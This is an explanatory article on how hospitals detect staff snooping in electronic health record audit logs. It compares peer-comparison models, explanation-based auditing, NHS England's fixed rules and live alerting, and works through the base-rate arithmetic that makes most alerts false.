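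The model reached an AUC of 0.99, and logistic regression, a simpler standard method, reached 0.97. But the test could not show whether links between individuals help. The experts had tended to pick suspicious staff and then label a sample of each person's accesses, so for each person in the data, either all of the accesses were violations or none were. A model given people's identities could have scored almost perfectly by memorising whose accesses were violations. Menon and colleagues therefore removed the identities and ran the model on clusters of staff and patients.

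The clusters still showed some useful patterns. Records of patients who had been dead for more than a year were especially likely to be accessed improperly. Accesses by clinical staff during working hours were mostly appropriate, except when the patient was a well-known person who had recently been in hospital. The hospitals' security officers preferred these insights to the extra accuracy. A privacy officer can turn either pattern into a simple rule without running the model.

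### Searching the database for a reason

Each line in the log names a patient and a member of staff. For *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre wrote software that looks for a chain of other hospital records connecting the two. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that appointment explains why Dr Dave opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the appointment and their working relationship together explain Nick's access. The chain has to end at the person who opened the record, because otherwise Alice's appointment with one person would explain access by anyone in the hospital.

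An explanation template is a general form of chain, such as "the patient had an appointment with this user". To find templates, the software starts from the patient, adds one link at a time, and drops any partial chain that accounts for less than 1% of accesses, because extending a chain cannot make it account for more. On six days of logs, this produced 277 templates, including all but one of those that the researchers had written by hand. Nobody has to label any accesses, but an administrator has to review the templates and decide which ones describe a good reason for access.

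The data came from the University of Michigan Health System. One week of its log holds about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The researchers also had records of appointments, visits and documents such as doctors' notes, and later added laboratory, medication and radiology records.

A nurse may open the same patient's record dozens of times in a week. The software counts a person's earlier access to a record as an explanation for later ones, which greatly affects the results.

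| Explanations the software could use | Accesses counted | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document with that user, or an earlier access by the same user | All, whole week | 90% |
| Appointment, visit or document with that user | First accesses, whole week | 11% |
| The same, plus earlier accesses and working groups | All, day seven | Over 94% |
| Direct links, including laboratory, medication and radiology records | First accesses, day seven | 34% |
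| Chains joining two kinds of record | First accesses, day seven | 51% |
| Chains that also use working groups | First accesses, day seven | 73% |

Later papers repeat the 94% figure. Hoang, for example, cites it without mentioning repeat accesses. The figures for first accesses better show how well the software can explain why somebody opened a record at all. They are somewhat too low, because some accesses that seem to be first accesses are repeats of earlier ones, made before the week began.

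Appointments usually name only the doctor, so the simplest templates explained few first accesses. To bring in nurses and other colleagues, the researchers inferred working groups from the first six days of the log, with a method similar to the one in CADS. Two people are linked when they open the same patient's record, and each shared patient adds less to the link the more people open that record. In the invented log, the two Ward 7 nurses share three patients whose records were each opened by three people, so their link has a strength of 0.33 (3 × 1/3 × 1/3). Nurse 1 and a midwife share one patient whose record four people opened, so their link has a strength of 0.06 (1/4 × 1/4). An algorithm then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

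The groups it found at Michigan made sense. One contained cancer centre staff and another contained psychiatric staff, including the medical students on rotation there that week. The groups also explained more accesses than the hospital's department codes did, partly because the codes put paediatric doctors and paediatric nurses in separate departments. The students would have moved on within weeks, so the hospital would have to recompute the groups regularly.

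### Too many excuses, and too few

Looser explanations cover more accesses, including improper ones. The researchers measured this by mixing the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired random staff with random patients. When the software used appointments, visits, documents and broad working groups, about 93% of the first accesses it explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66%, so about one in three explained accesses was fake. The researchers suggest using broad groups for some kinds of record and narrower ones for others.

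A real snooper's access would often be harder to detect than a random pairing of staff member and patient. If a nurse reads a former partner's notes while he is a patient on her ward, the software will count the access as explained because her colleagues are treating him. The template for repeat accesses has a worse flaw. If a receptionist improperly opens a neighbour's record on Monday, that access will explain another on Tuesday. A hospital could fix this by accepting a repeat access only when the first one has its own explanation.

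Most of the unexplained accesses were due to missing data. A quarter of the first accesses were to records of patients with no appointment, visit or document in the data, largely because the data covered only the weeks around the log. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthetics, the records department, the paging service, and a team of nurses who put in drips all over the hospital. The data did not record who had asked those nurses to come.

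Even with over 94% of accesses explained, too many remain for any privacy office to investigate. If day seven was typical, it had about 640,000 accesses, a seventh of the week's log, and up to 39,000 of them had no explanation. A hospital would need to add more explanations or rank the unexplained accesses.

In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2013) added explanations by using patients' diagnoses to work out a clinical reason for an access. A diagnosis of cancer could explain why staff at a cancer centre opened the record. This partly answers Shehmar's doubt that software could match a patient's condition to a colleague's role. However, it would also make an access look justified when a member of the cancer team opened any cancer patient's record out of curiosity.

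### "Unlike colleagues" and "no recorded reason"

A staff member's access can differ from those of their colleagues and still have a recorded reason, or resemble them and have none. The table shows how the two approaches would probably treat five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Comparison with colleagues | Search for a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse opens a neighbour's record on another ward | Stands out if few people have opened the record | Finds none |
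| A nurse reads a former partner's notes on her own ward | Looks normal | Finds one, because her colleagues are treating him |
| Ten colleagues from one office open a celebrity's record | Look normal beside one another | Finds none |
| A specialist nurse puts in a drip on a ward she rarely visits | Stands out | Finds none unless the hospital records the request |
| A doctor sees a patient and writes the note the next day | Looks normal | Finds none until the note exists |

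Fabbri raised the problem in the last row himself in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*. By then he was running Maize Analytics, which sells access-auditing software, so he had a commercial interest in arguing that hospitals should look at the context of accesses and not merely count them. His example still holds, and it suggests that a search for reasons should wait a day or two before anyone sees the results. That delay is too long to stop bulk copying.

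Comparing staff with their colleagues uses only the audit log, so gaps in the hospital's other records, such as a missing appointment, don't affect it. It does need enough shared patients to place a person, so agency nurses and new starters are hard to judge, and some links are lost if the hospital leaves one of its systems out of the log. Searching for a reason for each access is more vulnerable to gaps in the other records, because each one leaves an access unexplained even though the person was doing their job. The Michigan researchers raised the share of first accesses that direct links could explain from 13% to 34% just by obtaining more tables.

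Searching for the reason behind an access gives an investigator much more to check. If the software finds no appointment, order, note or working relationship that connects a nurse to a patient, the privacy officer can check each of these, then ask the nurse why she opened the record. She may have covered a shift that the rota does not show, which the ward manager can confirm. A distance of 0.59, like an autoencoder's error, gives the officer nothing specific to check. *Explanation-Based Auditing* makes the same criticism of CADS, and adds that scoring whole users is poorly suited to staff who behave well except on one occasion.

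A hospital could combine the two approaches by first setting aside the accesses that have a recorded reason, then ranking the rest by comparing each user with colleagues. The nurse on the wrong ward would then come before the doctor who has yet to write a note. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* describes a simpler method at a large university medical centre. The centre divided more than 60,000 real accesses into plausible and questionable ones without labelled examples, and hospital staff and outside experts checked the results by hand. The data protection officer now reviews the questionable accesses instead of random samples.

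## How does a trained model raise alerts on live logs?

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on old logs. To catch a thief who is still copying records, a hospital has to connect the model to the live log, update each person's figures as new entries arrive, and decide which scores justify an alert. The University General Hospital of Heraklion, on Crete, connected a model to its live log in an EU-funded pilot.

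### The Heraklion pilot

The hospital, known as PAGNI, was one of four pilot sites for HEIR, a three-year project on hospital cybersecurity that began in September 2020. Lampropoulos, Zarras and colleagues (2023) report in *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector* that the hospital information system, the laboratory system and the imaging archive supplied about 2.5 million log records covering 20 months, or roughly 4,100 a day. Each record gave the user, the case or admission, the action, and whether the user had connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link from outside. The actions included updating a medical history, requesting laboratory tests and uploading a document.

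These fields could show that a clerk had started writing surgery reports, or that a login normally used inside the hospital had connected from outside. They give little indication of whether the user had a reason to open a patient's case. Even the VPN field must be interpreted carefully, because outside connections are routine for staff at primary care units around Heraklion, who use a VPN to reach the system.

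The project team trained a model on the old records, which the team describes as anonymised, and linked the model to the live log. When the model finds unexpected behaviour, an IT administrator gets a notification and opens HEIR's main screen. The administrator selects the hospital information system's server, looks at the anomalies on a timeline and in a table of details, and filters them by time. If the activity looks abnormal and the server's memory and processor use have also risen, the administrator tells the system's support team.

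Checking the server makes sense for malware or a large export, but reading a neighbour's notes for 50 seconds puts no noticeable load on it. An administrator who followed this procedure could therefore easily dismiss a correct alert. The procedure also has no step for asking a ward manager or privacy officer whether the user had a reason to read the notes.

### What HEIR reported

Lampropoulos and colleagues do not say how many alerts the model raised at Heraklion or how many were right. They describe the alert as a planned scenario and give no example of an access that triggered one. *A Secure Healthcare Environment for Informatics Resilience*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists two later project documents where such figures would belong, one on the outcomes of the final demonstrations and one assessing the whole framework. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the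 project's public summary of its first 18 months, has no results for anomaly detection. The pilot is therefore evidence that a hospital can link a model to its live log, but it gives no indication of the model's precision or recall.

The algorithm used in the Heraklion pilot is also uncertain. The white paper says that the choice between supervised and unsupervised learning depended on the hospital, but its account of the pilot names no algorithm. HEIR's project slides, *A Secure Healthcare environment for informatics resilience* (2023), report that the team tested several supervised algorithms, chose Random Forest, trained it on synthetic data modelled on one pilot's real data, and ran it on data from PAGNI.

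Unlike Isolation Forest, Random Forest builds many decision trees from examples labelled normal or anomalous. The trees vote on each new case, and the score is the fraction that vote "anomalous", so 62 votes out of 100 give a score of 0.62. Synthetic data supplies the labels, since its creators know which anomalies they invented, but the model then learns to recognise only those kinds of anomaly.

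The white paper instead says that the team trained the Heraklion model on the old logs. Training a Random Forest requires labels, so the team may have labelled the logs, mixed in synthetic anomalies, or changed algorithms after the slides. If it kept Random Forest, the best-documented live pilot was not unsupervised.

It is also unclear whether the hospital kept using the model. An undated PAGNI working document on the hospital's strengths and weaknesses lists three HEIR tools in use: an overall security score, a check for vulnerable software and a network monitor. It doesn't list anomaly detection. It also gives limited access to cybersecurity experts as a weakness, which would make it hard to follow up alerts from any model.

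### From log line to alert

A live system usually starts with a message stream. Each hospital program publishes its log lines to a named channel, and other programs subscribe to the channels they need. HEIR's modules exchange data through Apache Kafka, a widely used message-streaming program. Because the modules are only loosely connected, if one fails, its output becomes unavailable but the others keep running.

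The next program updates each login's features, such as the number of records opened in the past 60 minutes, with every new log line. A count for the whole shift would be misleading, because by ten in the morning every nurse has done far less than on a full day. The program must also clean the data exactly as the team did before training. If the team deleted duplicate lines from the old logs but the live program does not, everyone will seem busier than their baseline.

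The model then scores the updated figures. In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy technician opens an average of 8 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 4, and the hospital has set a z-score threshold of 4. At 14:00, someone using the technician's password starts opening a new record every 30 seconds.

| Time | Records in past 60 minutes | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 1 | −1.75 | No alert |
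| 14:12 | 25 | +4.25 | Alert opens a new case |
| 14:30 | 61 | +13.25 | Added to the same case |
| 14:59 | 119 | +27.75 | Added to the same case |

If an administrator locks the account at 14:20, the thief has seen 41 records. An overnight program would have found the pattern only after the thief had finished. Live scoring helps much less with a single nosy lookup, which is over before anyone can read the alert.

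Without grouping, every record from the 25th onwards would raise its own alert, 95 of them by 14:59. A hospital can combine alerts about the same login within a day into one case. It can also group alerts by patient, so that 40 colleagues opening a celebrity's record appear as one case. If the system keeps adding alerts to a case that a reviewer has closed, a thief could continue unnoticed, so the system should reopen the case if the score rises sharply or the activity changes.

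Finally, the system has to show someone the alert. HEIR's display places anomalies on the same timeline as events from individual computers, which helps an administrator see whether a strange login followed a malware infection. A privacy officer would need other information, such as the patient's ward, the user's role and the figures that made the access unusual.

### Setting the threshold by workload

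Without labelled examples, a hospital cannot choose the threshold that catches the most improper accesses for a given number of false positives. It can choose one that produces a manageable number of cases. The calculation starts with the time available:

cases per week = review hours per week ÷ hours per case

Suppose the reviewers have 15 hours a week and a first check takes half an hour on average, so they can handle 30 cases a week. The team then scores eight recent weeks of logs that it did not use for training, groups the alerts as the live system would, and counts the cases at several thresholds. For a hospital with about 29,000 log records a week, close to Heraklion's average, the results might look like this invented example.

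| Threshold | Records above it in eight weeks | Cases after grouping | Cases per week | Review hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,600 | 2,400 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 700 | 240 | 30 | 15 |
| 6 | 200 | 80 | 10 | 5 |

A threshold of 5 fits the available time. It flags 700 of about 232,000 records, or 0.3%.

With a fixed threshold, a team expecting 30 cases a week would often get 25 or 35, even if cases arrived independently and at a steady rate, and a change in working patterns could bring far more. The team could instead review the 30 highest-scoring cases each week and let the threshold vary. That keeps the workload steady, but the list will include ordinary activity in quiet weeks and leave out serious cases in bad ones.

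A single threshold for all staff can fill the queue with the same few groups, such as on-call doctors and bed managers. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each role, but a small role with its own quota would then produce cases even when its members had done nothing unusual. Alerts about stolen passwords need their own queue because they shouldn't wait for the weekly review.

Workload determines how many cases people review but doesn't affect how many of those involve improper access, which depends mainly on the base rate. A team can get some idea of what falls below the threshold by using a few of its 30 review slots for randomly chosen accesses, but improper access is so rare that a small sample will usually contain none.

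### When normal activity changes

A threshold that produces 30 cases a week in March may produce 300 in April if activity has changed and the baseline still describes March, a problem called drift. According to its documentation, AIDEAS's *Anomaly Detector*, a monitoring tool for industrial machines, treats the conditions in its training data as normal and must be retrained when they change. Hospital conditions change more often than those of most machines, and for many reasons at once.

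A software update can shift everyone's figures overnight. Suppose ward nurses open an average of 12 records a shift, with a standard deviation of 4, and the old software logs one line per record. If the new version logs one line per screen, and nurses view three screens per record, the average nurse now has 36 lines and a z-score of +6. The model would raise alerts for every ward on the same morning. At Nottingham, a baseline from before the switch to Nervecentre would have been based on screens that staff no longer used.

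Other changes affect particular groups. Staff on a newly opened ward use computers that are not in the training logs and share patients with new colleagues. In an epidemic, managers may move surgical nurses to medical wards, and infection control staff may open several times their usual number of records. Summer rotas leave fewer people covering more wards. Twenty months of logs, as at Heraklion, cover every season, but a model trained on logs from January to June has no data from August.

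Tracking the share of accesses above the threshold in each ward can reveal drift. If one nurse's scores jump, a reviewer should look at that nurse's accesses. If the whole ward's scores jump on the day its software changed, the baseline is probably out of date. A jump across many wards can also be the start of mass snooping, so the reviewer should check whether the flagged staff all opened the same patient's record.

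Drift can also reduce alerts. If an update renames the field for outside connections, the live program may count zero of them, and someone stealing records from home will look as if they are on the ward. A week without alerts may also only mean that part of the log has stopped arriving. A hospital should therefore monitor how many lines arrive from each system and how often each field is empty.

### Retraining without learning the misuse

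Models are usually retrained regularly on recent logs to keep up with changes in hospital activity. A short training period lets the model adapt quickly but misses seasonal patterns. A longer period captures those patterns but also includes outdated activity, such as that of a ward that closed last year. If misuse grows slowly enough, frequent retraining also makes it part of the baseline.

Suppose a clerk opens an average of 10 records a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 3. The clerk then starts looking up extra people, adding two more a day each month. The next table compares a baseline that the hospital retrains every month, using only the previous month's data, with one that it never retrains. The standard deviation stays at 2.

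| Month | Records a day | z-score, retrained monthly | z-score, original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 14 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | 16 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 18 | +1 | +4: alert |
| 12 | 34 | +1 | +12: alert |

After a year the clerk opens more than three times as many records as before, but the retrained model has never raised an alert. The original baseline raises one in the fourth month. But it would also raise an alert if the clerk's clinic had grown, which is why the model is retrained.

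The hospital can keep an older model running beside the new one and have a person review anyone whose scores differ greatly between them. It can also compare a clerk with colleagues, since a growing clinic should make all its clerks busier. It could update group baselines every month and personal ones less often.

Before retraining, the team should remove from the training data any accesses that an investigation has found improper, and hold back those still under review. If the team removed every access that raised an alert, the model's definition of normal would get narrower with each retraining. Most of those accesses may be legitimate, such as those from night cover or an unusually busy shift, and removing them shrinks the standard deviation. The new model then flags activity that the old one accepted, and the team removes that too.

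### Staff with no history

New starters have no personal baseline, so a hospital can score them against their role until they have worked for a few months. A smoother version blends the two:

blended average = (n × own average + k × group average) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of shifts the person has worked, and k is the number of shifts the hospital wants the group average to count for. Suppose ward nurses average 12 records a shift, k is 20, and a new nurse has averaged 20 records over her first 5 shifts. Her blended average is (5 × 20 + 20 × 12) ÷ 25 = 13.6, close to the group's. After 60 shifts at the same pace, it is 18, close to her own.

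With a low k, the model adapts quickly to each person's own activity, even if that person starts snooping in their first week. A high k makes the model keep flagging a nurse whose job differs from her colleagues' jobs. If a hospital reuses temporary logins for agency staff, it has to clear the old history each time, or the model will compare the new nurse's activity with the previous nurse's baseline.

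Someone returning after a year's leave, or moving from surgery to maternity, has a history, but it no longer applies. The hospital can treat them as a new starter by resetting n to zero on the day of the change. This works only if the monitoring system receives the change from the staff list before the person's new activity triggers alerts.

### Fixed rules and NHS England's list

A hospital can also raise live alerts without a model. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, last edited on 8 July 2026, lists eleven kinds of access that may suggest a problem and says that some of them can trigger live alerts. The guidance is for staff responsible for patient information. It accompanied a July 2026 letter from NHS England's chief executive, Sir Jim Mackey, asking NHS trusts for a tougher response to improper access (NHS England, *Preventing unlawful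 access to patient records*).

| Flag | Fixed rule or baseline | What the system needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Own record, or one with the same name | Fixed | Staff names, ideally matched to patient numbers |
| Someone who has died | Fixed | Date of death |
| Record inactive for over a year | Fixed | Date of last activity |
| Several records with the same surname | Fixed, once "several" has a number | Patient names |
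| A colleague | Fixed | Staff list matched to patients |
| A relative | Fixed | Family relationships |
| Someone who lives close by | Fixed, once "close" has a distance | Home addresses |
| Someone well known | Fixed | An up-to-date list of names |
| Child's record, opened by staff with no child-specific role | Fixed | Patient's age and staff roles |
| Unusually many records opened by one person | Baseline | Usual activity for that person or role |
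| One patient's record opened unusually often | Baseline | Usual activity for that kind of patient |

The guidance bases both volume flags on departures from usual patterns of use but gives no method for calculating those patterns. A fixed limit, such as 100 records a shift, would flag every bed manager and miss a ward nurse who went from 12 records to 50. Both flags therefore need a baseline, whether a simple average or a machine-learning model.

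The nine fixed rules are better at catching ordinary snooping. A nurse who opens her neighbour's record even once triggers the rule about people who live close by. The rules also work on a person's first day, and past misuse does not change them, so a receptionist who has looked up her neighbours for two years triggers the same alert as one who does it for the first time.

Some alerts depend on information that the audit log lacks, and NHS England warns that setting them up may require extra administrative work and links to other systems. Someone also has to keep that information current. For example, the victims of a local attack are not on a list of well-known people until somebody adds them.

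Fixed rules can also raise many alerts about ordinary work. Staff who review deaths open the records of dead patients every day. A receptionist opens an inactive record when a patient returns to a clinic after 18 months. Emergency doctors and radiographers treat children without a child-specific role. If a hospital matched surnames alone, and 1% of its patients were called Smith, a nurse named Smith who opened 60 records a shift would trigger the own-name flag on about 45% of her shifts (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

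Because a rule is either met or not, a hospital can reduce these alerts by combining conditions, but not by raising a score threshold. For example, it can flag access to an inactive record only when the patient has no appointment, referral or recent admission. Each added condition removes legitimate accesses from the alerts but also gives a snooper another way to go unnoticed.

Fixed rules and a trained model can both miss some improper access. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* that updated NHS England guidance confirms access is lawful for legitimate and appropriate work purposes, but lists opening a former patient's record without a current reason as unlawful. If the patient was on the ward three months ago and has no personal connection to the doctor, none of the fixed rules applies. A model may also rate the access as normal, because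 the doctor has opened that record many times before.

Live or automatic checks are spreading. NHS Wales created a national audit system that produces automated reports, and Shelley wrote that it could spot staff looking up relatives or colleagues. In the tender notice *National Intelligent Integrated Audit Solution* (2026), Digital Health and Care Wales seeks a system to monitor access to the single patient record and other national clinical systems across all seven Welsh health boards. In November 2026 the ICO wrote to over 200 health leaders across the UK, asking them to confirm that they have effective monitoring for suspicious access. It expects anyone who has not reviewed their arrangements in the past six months to do so within three months, but lets them choose between rules and models.

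A hospital can run fixed rules and the model on the same message stream and send both kinds of alert to one review queue. If the rules produce 20 cases a week and the team has time for 30, it can review only ten from the model, so the model's threshold has to rise from 5 to 6.

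## How many alerts are false?

Even with a good model, most alerts about individual accesses will probably be false, because nearly all accesses are proper. Wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces far more alerts than correctly flagging most of the few improper ones.

### The base-rate calculation

Precision depends on recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of proper accesses that raise an alert:

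precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a hospital logs 100,000 accesses a day, of which 10 are improper. Its model flags 80% of the improper accesses and 1% of the proper ones. These numbers are invented, since no hospital knows its true base rate. The model would flag 8 improper accesses and about 1,000 proper ones each day, so its precision would be 8 ÷ 1,008, or 0.8%. If a first check of each alert takes half an hour, checking one day's alerts would take 63 people eight hours each.

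Here the false-positive rate is 1%, but over 99% of alerts are false. The two figures are easy to confuse.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alerts a day and a precision of about 7%. For half the alerts to be right, the model could flag only 8 of the 99,990 proper accesses, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. Raising the threshold to reach that rate will also lose some of the 8 true alerts. The next table keeps recall at 80% and varies the other two numbers.

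| Improper accesses | Precision if 1% of proper accesses raise an alert | If 0.1% do | If 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that an access is improper by recall ÷ false-positive rate, which is 80 in the invented hospital, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become 80 to 9,999, a precision of 0.8%. Suppose the hospital then searches for a recorded reason for each flagged access, and this check keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 10% of the false ones. The odds rise by another factor of 9, and precision reaches 6.7%, or about 7 true alerts among 107.

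That gain assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The model may flag an agency nurse on an unfamiliar ward, and she may also have no recorded link to her patients because nobody added her to the rota. Both checks would then be wrong about her for the same reason.

Precision also depends on what the model scores. If 5,000 people use the system each day and 10 of them make an improper access, scoring each person's day instead of each access gives a base rate of 1 in 500. With the same 80% recall and 1% false positive rate, the hospital gets 8 true alerts and about 50 false ones, a precision of 14%. But a single improper lookup barely changes a person's daily totals, so recall would probably be much lower than 80%, and the reviewer would still have to find the improper access among everything that person opened that day.

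The base rate also varies greatly within one log. As of February 2026, up to 39 of the 98 people who had opened the victims' records at Nottingham could still have been at fault, so flagging all 98 without any model would have had a precision of up to 40%. Hospitals can raise precision by looking where misuse is more common, but they can then miss misuse of the records of patients whom nobody thought to check.

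### Why published scores look better

Researchers usually test detectors on data with a far higher share of anomalies than a hospital's logs would have. In one table in Iqbal and colleagues' study of invented logs, 9.5% of test entries are anomalous, or 95 in every 1,000. On 1,000 such entries, the detector from the invented hospital would catch 76 anomalies and wrongly flag 9 of the 905 normal entries. Its precision would be 89%, compared with 0.8% in the hospital.

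The VAE's 92% precision in that study would fall in the same way. It caught 94% of the anomalies and flagged 0.48% of the normal entries. At those rates, 100,000 entries with 10 improper accesses among them would produce about 9 true alerts and 477 false ones, a precision of about 2%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports an accuracy of about 99% for a support vector machine trained on labelled data from a UK hospital. The detector in the invented hospital is also 99% accurate, and a program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

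The AUC doesn't change with the base rate, so it is fairer for comparing models, but it can still mislead readers about the workload. Menon and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.99 with labelled accesses from Boston. This means that, on average, 1% of proper accesses score higher than an improper one, or about 1,000 in a hospital with 100,000 accesses a day.

### Fixed rules that match the invented anomalies

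Hoang's simulation of eight hospitals and clinics used two datasets, one of 500 sessions with 99 anomalies and one of about 1,000 sessions with 200 anomalies. The larger dataset includes extra details, such as department and shift type, that make the anomalies harder to pick out. The paper's summary and results section give different figures.

| Where the figures appear | Sessions | Fixed rules | Isolation Forest |
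|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 500 | Recall 1.00, precision about 0.85 | Fewer alerts, lower recall |
| Results section | 500 | Recall 0.00 | Recall about 0.23, precision about 0.77 |
| Results section | About 1,000 | Recall about 0.48 | Recall about 0.09, precision above 0.9 |

The rules cannot have caught both all and none of the same anomalies. Hoang attributes the zero to the rarity of provider mismatches, in which staff at one organisation open the record of a patient at another. But only one of the five rules described uses a mismatch, so the zero may come from an earlier, simpler set of rules.

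Perfect recall would not be surprising, because the rules look for the same five things that Hoang simulated as anomalies: accesses from another organisation without a referral, accesses long after discharge, night accesses by daytime staff, extremely long or short sessions, and rapid repeat views of one record. Hoang writes that the rules "instantiated the anomaly definitions". A recall of 1.00 therefore shows mainly that the rules match the definitions used to create the anomalies. It does not measure how well the rules detect snooping that their author did not think of.

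The precision of 0.85 is slightly more informative, because a normal session can meet a rule by chance. With all 99 anomalies caught, it implies about 17 false alerts among 401 normal sessions, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. At that rate, the invented hospital would get about 4,400 false alerts a day, and precision would be 0.2%.

Hoang gave Isolation Forest the true share of anomalies, which a hospital could not supply, and it still missed more than three quarters of them. Its reported figures for the smaller dataset are also inconsistent. The false-positive rate of about 7% would mean 28 false alerts against 23 true ones, which gives a precision of about 45%, not the reported 77%.

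The simulation therefore gives little support to Hoang's advice to start with rules. The advice may still be sound, because a reviewer can see why a rule raised an alert.

### Where the right answers come from

To calculate precision or recall, researchers need to know which accesses were actually improper. They get this ground truth in four main ways.

| Source of ground truth | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
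|---|---|---|
| Anomalies that researchers add to a log | Recall for that type of anomaly | Recall for real snooping |
| A log of simulated users | How methods compare on the same invented work | How often real work raises false alerts |
| Experts who review a sample | Precision among the accesses they review | Recall, unless the sample includes many accesses that raised no alert |
| Misuse confirmed by an investigation | Whether a method would have caught those cases | Misuse that nobody noticed |

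Adding invented accesses to a real log keeps its messiness, but researchers must assume that the original accesses are proper, so any real snooping the model finds counts as a false positive. The invented accesses can also be too easy to detect, as in the tests that paired random staff with random patients.

Results on simulated users can depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. Yeng and colleagues compared several algorithms on hospital logs they had generated. The best precision was 0.655 in one set of results and 0.998 in another, where the algorithms sorted activity into malicious and non-malicious classes. The best recall was 0.977. A hospital can't tell from these figures what precision to expect on its own logs.

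Expert review comes much closer to showing how many alerts are false. The Boston labels that Menon and colleagues used come from Boxwala and colleagues (2011), who had security officers label real accesses and then asked for more labels on selected examples, a method called active learning. Boxwala's team trained a logistic regression model on these labels, so the approach was supervised.

The labels are unrepresentative, which makes detection look easier than it is. The officers could study only a few hundred cases in each review period and tended to pick conspicuous ones. About one in eight labelled accesses is a violation, a share over 1,000 times higher than in the invented hospital. A model trained on those labels becomes good at finding what the officers already found suspicious. Near the end of the study, the hospitals investigated accesses that the model had picked out and disciplined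 some staff, so at least some of its alerts were right. Menon and colleagues report these outcomes but not how many accesses were investigated, so precision can't be calculated.

Estimating recall from a random sample would take a lot of work. If one access in 10,000 is improper, experts would have to review about 30,000 random accesses for a 95% chance of finding even one improper access. At half an hour each, that is around nine years of work for one person.

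Confirmed cases are the most trustworthy evidence about the accesses they cover, but they over-represent the kinds of misuse hospitals already know how to find, such as looking up a patient who is in the news. In Liverpool, nobody could check the flagged logins against real people, so there was no ground truth.

### What reviewers find in real alerts

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Get Your Workload in Order* that fixed rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center produced over 30,000 alerts on a working day, from about 1.8 million accesses. Almost 80% of the accesses were repeats, in which an employee reopened a patient's record they had already opened that day. After removing the repeats, the researchers counted about 420 alerts a day from seven alert types.

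In a follow-up, *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) used logs from 56 working days in 2017. They counted about 192,000 distinct accesses and 461 alerts a day, so the rules flagged 0.24% of accesses. A shared surname alone accounted for 197 of the daily alerts, and living within half a mile of the patient for another 140. In a further 58, the employee and the patient had the same surname and address, so the employee was probably opening a relative's record or their own. Both studies assume that most alerts are false, but neither establishes how many of these were.

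*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) comes closer to measuring false alerts. Hedda and colleagues examined 8 million accesses from one week and found that five simple clinical reasons together explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged ones. This is best read as the minimum share of false alerts, because a flagged access with no recorded reason may still be legitimate. Some flags also came up more often than theory predicted. That could mean snooping, but hospital staff and patients tend to live in the same area, so some nurses will properly treat their neighbours.

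Hospitals that use commercial monitoring software report much higher precision. Two American centres have published figures from their use of Protenus, which creates cases for privacy staff to investigate. Johns Hopkins Medicine's figures are in *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018), and the University of Rochester Medical Center's are in *Just Culture or Just Accountability* (2024), a staff bulletin.

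| | Johns Hopkins | URMC |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Cases | 20 to 40 a month, or about 600 to 1,200 | 4,859 |
| Violations found | 237 | 30% of cases, or about 1,460 |
| Share of cases that were violations | About 20% to 40% | 30% |

These numbers suggest that privacy staff can work with alerts that are right about a third of the time. They are consistent with the base-rate calculation because the software filters the log heavily before it reports a case. Protenus analysed over 30 million accesses a day at Johns Hopkins, so privacy staff received one case for every 20 to 45 million. Each case may combine many log lines, and the software can drop all but the strongest signals. Many cases also concerned relatives, colleagues or well-known patients, where misuse is probably more common than in the log as a whole.

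Neither hospital can calculate its recall from these figures, because a system that found one violation in a hundred could have the same 30% precision as one that found nearly all. Both hospitals published the numbers in articles warning staff not to snoop, and some of the cases may have started with a complaint instead of an alert. URMC describes the software as an auditing tool and lists categories that resemble fixed rules, so the results may be weak evidence about unsupervised models.

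### Vendors' accuracy claims

Protenus advertises "up to 95% accuracy" in telling proper from improper accesses on its product page, *Protect Patient Privacy*, and puts the average hospital's log at 60 million events a month. If the software were wrong about 5% of those events, it would raise around 3 million false alerts a month, which no customer would tolerate. The 95% must therefore describe something other than the full log, perhaps a test set or only the cases that reach a reviewer. A buyer can't calculate precision from it without knowing the base rate and how the accuracy was measured.

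Bluesight, which sells the monitoring product PrivacyPro, uses the same figure. Rosenberg's post on the company's blog, *How to Reduce False Positives in Privacy Monitoring Without Missing Real Risk*, lists machine-learning monitoring as having a low false-positive rate and cites "up to 95% accuracy" as evidence. Accuracy is a different measure, so it does not establish a low false-positive rate.

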